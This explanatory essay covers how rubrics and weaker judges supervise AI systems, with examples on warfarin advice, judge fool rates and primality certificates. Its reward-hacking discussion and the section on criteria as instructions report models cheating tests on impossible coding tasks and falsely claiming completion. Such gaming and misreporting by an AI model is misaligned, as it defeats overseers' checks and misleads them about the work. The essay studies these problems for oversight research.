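# Clear evaluation criteria and the limits of a weaker judge

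## Written criteria in the supervision of AI systems

People who supervise an AI system, whether they are training it or deciding if its work is fit to use, often write down in advance the criteria a good output must meet, such as "the proof is valid" or "the code has no security flaws." Each criterion is a condition that an output either meets or fails. The judge, who may be a person but is increasingly another AI model, decides whether a particular output meets it. Since about 2025, developers have relied heavily on written criteria for both training and testing. Supervising this way is hardest when the judge is weaker, meaning less able at the task than the system whose output it judges.

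### Training on a reward

A large language model first learns to predict text. A second round of training then shapes how the model uses that ability, and much of this round is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring method gives each one a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a common version in its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer gets a reward, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from it. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer scores +0.75 and the other three score −0.25. Training then makes the first answer more probable and the others less probable. The procedure doesn't account for any aspect of an answer's quality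 that the reward leaves out.

The reward is easy to obtain when a program can check the answer. For a maths problem with a known solution, the program compares the model's final answer with that solution. For code, it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked very well in those two fields. DeepSeek extended it to other tasks by having a model invent problems together with the programs that check them. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants that day must have a rating of at least 4.0 and together cost less than 350 yuan, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. DeepSeek describes such tasks as "hard to solve but easy to verify", because finding a plan that fits means searching through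 a huge number of combinations, while a short program can confirm that a finished plan obeys the rules. It generated 1,827 environments of this kind.

Most of the work people want from these systems cannot be checked by such a program. Legal memos, advice to patients and research plans have no answer key. Several answers may be good for different reasons, and somebody has to judge them.

Supervising an AI system becomes a research problem of its own when the system may know more than the people checking it. This problem is called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". No AI system broadly exceeded human abilities at the time, so Anthropic proposed studying the problem with tasks that human specialists can do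 but that neither unaided non-specialists nor the AI systems of the day can do. The non-specialists act as the weaker judge, and the specialists can assess afterwards how well they did.

### From reward models to rubrics

For some years, the usual way to get a reward without a checking program was to learn it from people's choices. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, trains on many of these choices until it can give any new answer a single score, higher for answers people would probably pick. That score serves as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

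A reward model trained on comparisons between answers is convenient because nobody has to put into words what a good answer is, but for the same reason its scores come without explanations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large volumes of comparisons to train on.

The alternative is to write the reasons down first as a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Each criterion is judged separately, and the weighted results are added up to give a score. Teachers have long marked essays this way. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a language-model rubric. Its criteria must be in ordinary language, be explicitly related to one another, divide into independent units, and be designed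 so that different evaluators can check each one separately and reproduce the result. The last requirement is an aim that a rubric's author may not achieve.

Rubric items tend to be short yes/no checks. Under the guidelines in *RubricBench* (2026), annotators put exactly one constraint in each item and write the items before seeing any candidate answer, so that they don't tailor the rubric to an answer they prefer. They also include unstated requirements that a request implies. For example, if a user wants a walking tour for the elderly, the rubric should require rest breaks and accessible routes.

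The judge is usually a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict. Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, compute the reward as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j$ is 1 if the judge's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with twenty criteria is comparable to a prompt with seven.

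Suppose that a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to use for back pain. The model's answer warns against ibuprofen and recommends the full daily dose of paracetamol for several weeks, all in plain words. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one invented criterion of each sort, and a judge who knows that prolonged use of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin, the marking goes like this:

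| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer warns that ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| The painkiller it recommends is safe for this patient at the stated dose and duration | 0.7 | no | 0 |
| The answer uses plain language | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 |

The contributions sum to 1.3 and the weights to 2.0, so the reward is 0.65. An answer with a safe recommendation would receive 1.0, so training would favour it.

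Scoring details vary between papers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives faults negative weights and credits the answer whenever the judge finds a fault absent, whereas Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as a positive statement ("The response avoids misinformation"). In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports using search tools, the judge can return one half as well as 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic check fits the same formula if it is treated as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, with a program instead of a judge supplying the 1 or 0.

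### What advocates claim for written criteria

The first argument for written criteria is that people can read them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list interpretability and controllability among the main reasons to use rubrics, since a person can see why an answer got its score and can choose which qualities earn reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which stress-tests machine-written rubrics, describes the resulting reward as "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted".

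People can read written criteria, so they can also dispute them. A hospital that thinks a criterion is wrong can delete it or change its weight, and the next round of training will use the new version. A reward model has no written criteria to edit, so someone who dislikes what it has learned has to gather more comparisons and retrain it.

Separate criteria also help developers diagnose a model's faults. A developer can learn very little from a reward of 0.65, but can see from a "no" on the second line of the warfarin rubric that the problem is the recommended painkiller. *APTER* (2026) uses the verdicts on separate criteria to identify which capability a model lacks, then targets that capability in further training. *DR Tulu* claims that concrete, well-defined items leave less room for a judge model's biases and yield scores that stay comparable from one run to the next.

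Some evidence supports the advocates. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on about 20,000 medical prompts, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings alone. They also had judge models of several sizes score pairs of answers, one approved by a practitioner and one altered by the researchers. Judges of every size picked out the approved answer more often with a rubric than without, and the smallest judges improved the most.

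So a rubric can help a weaker judge, at least with this kind of answer. But a stronger model wrote these rubrics using a reference answer, and rubrics written without one helped less. Part of what the small judges received was therefore expert knowledge of the right answer, broken into items they could check against the text. Nobody has such a reference answer for a superhuman output, one that even experts could not have produced or cannot reliably assess unaided.

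### OpenAI's search for the rubric inside a reward model

The appeal of readable criteria is perhaps clearest in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026), which works backwards from a finished reward model, searching for a written rubric that would reproduce its choices. One model proposes rubrics. A fixed judge model applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the rubric scores well if the judge's preferences closely match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning trains the proposing model to write better rubrics, and its prompt changes based on earlier attempts.

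The team did this for reward models from two populations, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For the ordinary users, a top-scoring rubric described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise as valid. The experts' rubric gave more weight to accuracy and exact instructions, and it penalized claims to have done things the model had not, such as "email sent". In a further test, on web page design, the reward model favoured a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken.

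Few people would include "minor inaccuracies are fine" or "buttons need not work" in a list of requirements. Once such a preference is written down, a developer can collect different data or add a separate reward for working buttons before training a model on it.

The rubrics only approximate the reward model. For the ordinary users, the judge with its rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs that the search had not used. Rubrics trained directly on the users' raw choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues also say it remains unclear how reliably removing a criterion from a rubric changes the behaviour of a model trained on it. Their work is better evidence that people can read written criteria than that people can correct a model by rewriting them.

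The search's early rubrics for the expert population had many explicit rules, such as one that capped the overall score at 3 if an answer cited invented references. The later rubrics, which agreed better with the reward model, had dropped most of the caps and weights and left the weighing to the judge. The best-performing version also left more to the judge's discretion at Scale AI, where the variant behind the 31% gain had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark instead of using a weighted sum.

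### Rubrics in 2026

Large developers now routinely use rubrics in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and for general tasks a judge model with a separate rubric for every prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no conventional reward models. It applies rules and test cases to tasks that are easy to verify and rubrics to the rest, and the model under training acts as its own judge. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and requires little human annotation, but it also means that people make fewer of the judgments. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still has a separate stage of human-feedback training after the stages with automatic checks.

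Many rubrics mix the two kinds of checking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tags each criterion either as one that a program can check against a known target or as "fuzzy", meaning that a model has to read and interpret the answer. Using a model as the judge is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge costs for a small training run of 50 steps.

Testing relies on rubrics at least as much. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria of HealthBench, and other groups have produced rubrics for court judgments, translation and the aesthetics of video. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies 41,180 criteria to 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. Of these, 12,218 describe content that an answer should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers against each criterion in a separate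 request. *PRBench* (2025) uses criteria for law and finance that experts wrote, with weights from −10 to 10. An independent expert reviewed each criterion, and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them.

That last figure is about whether the criteria are the right ones. It doesn't show whether a judge applies them correctly to a given answer, and neither does nearly anything else people can read in a rubric, including its wording and weights. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that needs another judge to decide whether a response satisfies it. In the warfarin patient's case, a judge who doesn't know that weeks of paracetamol can strengthen the drug's effect will pass the second line and raise the reward from 0.65 to 1.0, and an audit of the rubric will find nothing wrong. Judge models do make errors on rubric items, and *RubricCraft*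 (2026) warns that a rubric's defects become the target of training once the rubric serves as a reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for verdicts to go wrong. A judge model rewarded in training only for choosing correctly between two answers can choose by length or style and then fill in the criteria to match.

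## Understanding a criterion and being able to apply it

Most people would call the second line of the warfarin rubric clear. It asks whether the recommended painkiller is safe for this patient at the stated dose and duration, and anyone can picture what would make that false: the patient takes the tablets as advised and comes to harm. But someone who calls a criterion clear may be claiming any of four things:

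1. The judge understands it, meaning that the judge knows what would make it true.
2. Different judges reach the same verdicts with it.
3. Those verdicts are correct.
4. It captures what its author cares about.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

Judges can understand a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. The warfarin rubric also asks for plain language, and two judges who both know what that means may differ on whether to pass an answer containing the word "anticoagulant". Researchers make such disagreements worse when they reword a criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compared papers that tested judge models on SummEval, a benchmark for text summaries. SummEval had told its human annotators to rate fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later paper gave its judge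 a different definition that included spelling and word choice. Another gave no definition, and a third repeated the original but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. Suppose two judges mark the warfarin answer and neither knows that warfarin interacts with paracetamol. Both pass the second line, and nothing in their verdicts reveals the mistake. A third judge with the same gap in knowledge would make the consensus look stronger. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20% of unsafe answers. If the judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three passes only about 10% of the unsafe answers. If all three miss the same ones, the vote still passes 20%, and the judges never disagree about an unsafe answer.

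Social scientists distinguish random error from systematic error. Random error makes repeated measurements scatter, and a measure with little of it is reliable. Systematic error pushes measurements the same way every time, which makes a measure invalid even if it is reliable. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that research on judge models has mostly studied reliability. Researchers who do test validity usually check whether a judge model's scores correlate with human ratings. This also tests agreement, so it is little evidence of validity if the humans were wrong too.

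Finally, a judge can apply a criterion correctly every time even if the criterion doesn't measure what matters. A word counter can reliably check whether a summary is under 200 words, but a summary that passes may still leave out the fact its reader needed.

### How much of a rubric's quality is wording

Developers can check a good deal about a rubric just by reading it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, a framework from Amazon for auditing rubrics, have a panel of three models vote on five properties of each criterion:

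- **Atomicity:** it measures a single behaviour.
- **Internal consistency:** its scoring conditions don't contradict each other.
- **Response observability:** a judge can evaluate it from the prompt, the response and any context supplied.
- **Operationalizability:** the conditions for high and low scores are concrete enough for a judge to apply.
- **Unambiguous scope:** it has clear limits on when it applies.

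The criterion "every step of the proof follows from earlier steps or from a theorem that the proof cites" measures one thing and doesn't contradict itself. It applies only to proofs, and the whole proof is on the page. It is also concrete, because a proof fails it if even one step doesn't follow. The criterion should pass on all five counts, but a judge who can't follow the mathematics couldn't apply it. Of the five, operationalizability is the most closely related to the judge's ability, but the panel votes on it without measuring any particular judge's errors.

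Roy and colleagues then tested the judges. Because a benchmark or training run receives a judge's scores, "not the rubric text alone", they treated the same judge model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. They compared their method of producing general-purpose rubrics with five earlier ones. For each method, they measured how far three judge models agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

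They also measured how easily a judge could be fooled. One model wrote 500 answers per criterion, each aiming at a high score while violating the criterion's intent. A judge model scored these out of 10. Another model, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer really was a cheat. The fool rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and that this verifier confirmed as cheats. The results, averaged over four datasets of human preferences, were:

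| Method | Properties passed, out of 5 | Agreement (alpha) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% |

Judges agreed far more when using Inverse CAI's rubrics than when using Auto-Rubric's, but attacks also fooled them much more often. AgentEval had the highest agreement, and its judges were seldom fooled. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge is wrong, and good form is no better. CritiQ's criteria were the best formed of the six, but judges using them agreed poorly and fell for 44% of the attacks.

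These fool rates need careful interpretation. They combine two faults, since a cheat may get through because the judge overlooks a plain breach or because the answer satisfies the criterion's wording but defeats its purpose. They also measure only answers written to deceive, and ordinary answers would presumably fool the judge less often. The verifier was also a model, and when three human annotators reviewed its work, their majority vote confirmed about 73% of the cheats it had flagged.

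### A definition of checkable

What a supervisor needs to know is how often a particular judge goes wrong on the outputs at hand. A criterion is checkable when a given judge, with given time and tools, applies it to a given kind of output with acceptably few errors. In symbols, let $C(x)=1$ if output $x$ really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let $V_{J,B}(x)=1$ if judge $J$, with a budget $B$ of time and tools, says that it does. For outputs $x$ of the kind in question there are two error rates:

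$$\text{false acceptance} = P\big(V_{J,B}(x)=1 \mid C(x)=0\big)$$

$$\text{false rejection} = P\big(V_{J,B}(x)=0 \mid C(x)=1\big)$$

A criterion is checkable if the judge's rates of rejecting good outputs and accepting bad ones are both below limits that the supervisor sets. The supervisor needs both limits because a judge can bring either rate to zero by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

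A criterion can therefore become easier or harder to check without any change in its wording. In the PReMISE experiments, one set of rubrics let a large judge model, Kimi K2.5, predict about 70% of people's choices between two answers. With the same rubrics, the much smaller Qwen3-32B predicted about 66%, which was worse than it did with no rubric. Checkability also depends on the judge's resources and the length of the work. A judge with a database of drug interactions could look up warfarin and paracetamol and mark the second line correctly. A student who can check a ten-line proof may be unable to follow a 200-page one.

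The effect of a judge's error rates also depends on how many of the outputs are good. Suppose a judge falsely accepts 20% of bad outputs and falsely rejects 5% of good ones. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are good, the judge accepts 855 good outputs and 20 bad ones, so about 2% of the accepted outputs are bad. If only 100 are good, the same judge accepts 95 good outputs and 180 bad ones, so about 65% of the accepted outputs are bad. A supervisor who moves from easy problems to hard ones, where the system fails more often, can go from the first situation to the second even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

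Measuring these rates requires someone to know the right answers, and for superhuman outputs nobody does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests two substitutes. Researchers can use tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist can't, which is also the idea behind Anthropic's 2022 proposal for studying scalable oversight. Or they can use research projects that finished after the AI system's training data ends, so the researchers know the results but the system wasn't trained on them. Either way, the supervisor learns the error rates on a similar kind of output and has to assume that they also hold for superhuman outputs.

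### Clear or unclear, checkable or not

Clarity, in the sense that people can say what would make a criterion true, and checkability can occur in any combination. The judge in this table is an educated adult with an afternoon and a computer:

| | This judge can check it | This judge cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | "The summary is under 200 words" | "This 60-page proof is valid" |
| **Unclear** | "The joke is funny" | "This line of research is promising" |

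A weaker judge can know that every step of a valid proof has to follow and still be unable to check a 60-page proof. A referee who works in the field might be able to apply the same criterion to all 60 pages. Even when the subject is difficult, a weaker judge can sometimes apply a criterion because a short piece of evidence (a witness) settles the question, though claims that something is absent rarely have one.

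People can often judge correctly without being able to state the criterion they are using. They usually recognise a face in a photograph, for example, but can't say how. Hardly anyone can write down what makes a joke funny either, though people can tell when one is. Jokes are a slightly special case, because a joke that amuses its audience is funny more or less by definition, whereas someone can be wrong about who is in a photograph. Reward models depend on people's ability to choose without giving reasons. Supervision can therefore succeed without a clear criterion, though having one doesn't guarantee success.

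The criterion "This line of research is promising" is hard both to understand and to apply. Experts disagree about what would make it true, and their record of predicting which research will succeed is uneven.

### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for a good result and on which people's judgment of the results is "systematically flawed". Their main example is estimating how likely it is that a new AI system isn't covertly pursuing goals of its own. Ten research papers may each give some evidence that it isn't. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results, and reviewers may not know the assumption is there.

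Bowkis and colleagues use "systematically flawed" to describe errors that reviewers share. They cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have made the mistaken answer look better supported. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems trained on human approval to make this problem worse by concentrating errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

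The two halves of Bowkis and colleagues' definition don't have to occur together. They give the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus, a fuzzy task that people find easy to judge. The reverse case, a clear criterion with flawed judgment, is harder to describe in their terms. They define "crisp" tasks, the opposite of fuzzy ones, as having clear evaluation criteria, so that "success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on correct answers", and one of their examples is proving a mathematical result. This definition makes verifiability part of what it means for a criterion to be clear.

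Yet the same paper lists "compelling but false mathematical proofs" among the errors of current models. A reader who is convinced by one of those proofs has a clear criterion but still reaches the wrong verdict. Grouping the two difficulties together does little harm to the paper's argument, which is about tasks that have both. But it could mislead a developer into thinking that a task becomes easy to supervise once someone has written good criteria for it.

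### Dummett and statements nobody can verify

Philosophers have long argued about a more extreme gap between understanding a statement and knowing whether it is true. The British philosopher Michael Dummett discussed the sentence "Jones was brave", said of a man who died without ever facing danger. People seem to understand the sentence well enough to say that it means something like "if Jones had faced danger, he would have stood firm", but nobody can now find out whether it is true.

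According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett took commitment to bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, as the defining feature of realism. *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, a companion to one of his essays, describes a behaviourist who thinks that being brave simply means reacting bravely when in danger. On that view, if someone never faced danger, nothing in their life could make the sentence "This person was brave" true or false.

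The wider case against realism starts from what it takes to understand a sentence. People show that they understand a sentence by responding properly to circumstances they can recognise, such as evidence for or against it. Wright (1979), in *Strawson on Anti-Realism*, asks how being sensitive to recognisable circumstances could amount to grasping something that might be true even if no one could ever recognise it, and he thinks it could not.

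*Truth-Conditions and Criteria* (1976), an exchange between Roger Scruton and Crispin Wright, contains a realist reply. A universal law such as "all copper conducts electricity" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no amount of testing can establish it conclusively. People still know which experiments count as tests of it. According to the realist, they can recognise these tests because they already grasp what the law claims. Dummett thought it incredible that the anti-realist argument worked for no subject, and almost as unlikely that it worked for every subject.

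Supervisors of AI systems don't need to settle this dispute. If the 60-page proof has a flaw on page 40, someone could find it, perhaps a specialist or the same judge after several years of study. An anti-realist can therefore agree that the criterion has a definite meaning, even though this judge can't tell this week whether the proof is valid.

The anti-realist can still ask: if people show their understanding by recognising cases, in what sense does a judge who can't recognise a valid 60-page proof understand "valid"? The judge shows this understanding on easier cases. The judge can check short proofs, knows that one invalid step makes a long proof invalid, and will change a verdict when someone explains which step fails. These abilities are good evidence of understanding, but they don't enable the judge to check the 60-page proof.

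### Credence goods

Economists have studied ordinary buyers in much the same position. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that people can assess before buying, such as clothes, from goods they can assess only by using, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the typical example is a repair.

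Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a leaking cooler, which sometimes needs only a new gasket and sometimes has to be replaced. A driver who pays for a new cooler understands what "the cooler needed replacing" means. But she can't tell from driving the car whether it was true, even if she watched the mechanic fit the new part, because the car now runs whether or not a gasket would have been enough. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) observes that a buyer who can tell which service she received often doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. The opposite fault is easier for her to discover, because if the mechanic changed only the gasket when the cooler was broken, it will start leaking again within days.

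Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also review field experiments on how often experts take advantage of this. In one, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. The researchers could count these cases because they knew the condition of the teeth and the cars beforehand. A real patient understands "this tooth needs a filling" as well as the researchers do, but doesn't already know the condition of the tooth.

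Some of the economists' remedies change the seller's incentives without informing the buyer. A mechanic who makes the same profit on a gasket as on a cooler has no reason to recommend the wrong one, but this only helps if he knows which one the car needs. An AI system may be unable to determine whether a 60-page proof it has written is valid. In that case, removing its incentive to mislead would still not give the judge a correct verdict.

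### The argument in full

The case against relying on clear criteria alone has four premises:

1. A criterion steers training, or the decision to accept an output, only through the judge's verdicts.
2. Knowing what a criterion means does not give a judge the ability to apply it.
3. On some important outputs of systems stronger than the judge, the judge's verdicts are often wrong.
4. Rewording the criterion, or splitting it into narrower ones, does not by itself repair those verdicts.

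Clear criteria alone are therefore not enough for a weaker judge to supervise superhuman outputs. This argument does not settle whether a judge with better tools, more time or expert help could reach correct verdicts.

The premises aren't equally secure. The examples of the driver with the new cooler and the judge who passes the paracetamol are enough to establish that understanding a criterion is not the same as being able to apply it. But how often judges err on the work of stronger systems is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a proof, a program and a piece of medical advice.

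The claim about rewording is the easiest to dispute, and PReMISE provides some evidence against it. Roy and colleagues had a model rewrite their criteria, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward, and the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement. But the model worked from a file of earlier verdicts already sorted into right and wrong, with the false acceptances marked, so something other than the criterion had to identify those mistakes first. A supervisor whose judges are all fooled by the same proof has no such file.

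### Criteria as instructions

One objection to the premise that a criterion acts only through verdicts is that the AI system can read the criterion itself. If a developer puts "every step of the proof must follow" into the prompt, the model may take more care over its steps, even if nobody can check them. Similarly, a client who knows nothing about wiring will probably get a safer house by telling the electrician to follow the safety code. AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and Roy and colleagues note that these documents can also serve as rubrics.

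This objection is right about instructions, and the premise has to be narrower than it first sounds. A criterion that serves as a test, in training or in deciding whether to accept a piece of work, has its effect through verdicts. The same sentence in a prompt has its effect through the model's own reading of it. Someone who hopes that instructions can make up for weak judges is then relying on several things about the model:

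- It takes the criterion in the sense its author meant.
- It is able to meet the criterion, and to notice when it hasn't. Telling a model to write valid proofs is little use if it can't see its own gaps.
- It acts on the instruction even when a convincing failure would earn the same reward.
- It goes on doing so for outputs that no judge can check, although training could reliably reward it only on outputs that judges could.

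Bowkis and colleagues discuss the last of these as generalisation. Some people expect that training models on more checkable tasks will make them perform well on the rest too. They can point out that models already write well, although good writing has no clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where the feedback is wrong.

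The paper describes a more deliberate approach of training on an easier task that resembles the real one. To get a model that can design an experiment revealing whether another model is honest, developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict flawed tests. Developers also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over to the real task, because nobody can judge the model's outputs there. The paper suggests two possible solutions, a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill will carry over or a better way to evaluate the real task, but neither exists yet.

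Models also may not reliably do as they are told when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two developers' own tests in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and a default rate doesn't show what happens when the prompt forbids cheating. Still, these models were good enough at programming to understand what passing a test meant. The testers could recognise the cheating because they knew that no real solution existed.

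Instructions can still help. A model told to recommend only safe painkillers may well give safer advice than one told nothing. But to decide whether to pass a particular answer on to a patient, the hospital needs either a correct judgment of that answer or good evidence that the model is reliable enough to use without one. That evidence has to come from questions where somebody could tell whether the advice was safe.

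## Why some clear criteria are cheap to check and others are not

A judge who passes the unsafe painkiller is missing a fact about a drug. Other clear criteria are hard to apply even for a judge who has every relevant fact, because the kind of claim being judged is hard to check. Prime and composite numbers are a simple example, since nobody disputes their definitions. A composite number is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and a prime is a whole number above 1 that isn't. "8051 is composite" and "8053 is prime" are equally easy to understand, but checking them takes very different amounts of work.

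The equation 83 × 97 = 8051 shows that 8051 is composite. The judge can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how anyone found the two factors. The factors are a witness, which is evidence that lets a judge confirm a claim with little work.

To confirm that 8053 is prime, the judge has to rule out every possible pair of factors. If 8053 were composite, its smallest factor above 1 would be a prime no larger than its square root, which is about 89.7. The judge therefore only needs to divide 8053 by the 24 primes up to 89, and each division leaves a remainder. A patient person can do this by hand in a few minutes. For a hundred-digit prime, the same method would take more than 10^47 divisions.

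Finding a witness can be far harder than checking it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2^67 − 1 is composite. According to *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975), Cole had needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He convinced the audience in a few minutes by writing out the arithmetic without speaking.

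### Existence claims and absence claims

The criterion "8051 is composite" claims that something exists, namely a pair of factors. "8053 is prime" claims that no such pair exists. In symbols, let $R(x,w)$ mean that $w$ passes some simple test against the output $x$, as 83 and 97 do against 8051. The two kinds of claim are then:

$$\text{existence: there is a } w \text{ such that } R(x,w)$$

$$\text{absence: for every } w, \text{ not } R(x,w)$$

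Supervisors of AI systems write both existence claims and absence claims as criteria. "The memo cites a court decision that supports its conclusion" is an existence claim, and a judge can confirm it by reading that decision. "The memo overlooks no decision against its conclusion" is an absence claim about everything the courts have published. "The code has no security flaws" is also an absence claim.

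Judges tend to make different mistakes with each kind. A judge who can't find the supporting decision may reject a good memo. The AI system can prevent this by citing the decision, and training on the judge's approval encourages it to do so. When the memo has overlooked a decision, a judge who fails to find it may accept a bad memo. Revealing that decision would expose the memo's fault, so training on approval doesn't encourage the system to reveal it.

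### A short witness for a prime number

Mathematicians have nevertheless found quick ways to confirm some claims that something does not exist. For example, a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, and Pratt proved that every prime has a short certificate of this, which a judge can check without trying all the possible factors.

The certificate for 8053 consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 8052, the number just below it: 8052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. The judge first checks that 2^8052 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8053. Then the judge divides 8052 by each of its different prime factors, raises 2 to the resulting power, and checks that the remainder is not 1:

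| Prime factor of 8052 | Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 8053 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^4026 | 8052 |
| 3 | 2^2684 | 3497 |
| 11 | 2^732 | 2180 |
| 61 | 2^132 | 6694 |

The judge never has to write out these enormous powers. Repeated squaring gets from 2 to 2^8052 in at most 24 multiplications, and the judge keeps only the remainder after each one.

We can show with a short argument that this proves 8053 is prime. The smallest positive exponent at which a power of 2 leaves a remainder of 1 must divide 8052. If it were smaller than 8052, it would also divide 4026, 2684, 732 or 132, and at least one remainder in the table would be 1. None is, so the exponent is 8052, and the powers from 2^1 to 2^8052 all leave different remainders. None of these remainders can share a factor with 8053, because multiplying by more 2s eventually brings each one back to 1, and a shared factor would remain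 after each multiplication. There are only 8,052 possible nonzero remainders, so they include every number from 1 to 8052, and no number between 1 and 8053 can be a factor of 8053.

For a number as small as 8053, all this is more work than 24 divisions, but the certificate is useful for large numbers. Pratt showed that every prime $p$ has a primality proof of at most $4\log_2 p$ lines, which is fewer than 1,330 lines for a hundred-digit prime.

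The judge also has to confirm that the listed factors are prime, or it can accept a composite number as prime. Suppose someone claims that 85 is prime and offers the number 4 with the factors 84 = 6 × 14. The calculations give the required results, since 4^84 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 85, while 4^14 and 4^6 both leave 16. But 85 is 5 × 17, and the false claim passes because 6 and 14 aren't prime. A full certificate therefore contains smaller certificates for 3, 11 and 61, which contain still smaller ones, down to the number 2.

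A judge can check the arithmetic in a primality certificate without knowing why it proves that a number is prime, but then has to trust someone else that the underlying theorem is correct. Wimmer and Noschinski (2013), in *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, made that easier by formalizing the proof that a number has a certificate exactly when it is prime, so a computer can check the reasoning. The judge still has to trust the proof-checking software and its statement of the theorem, but doesn't need to follow the number theory.

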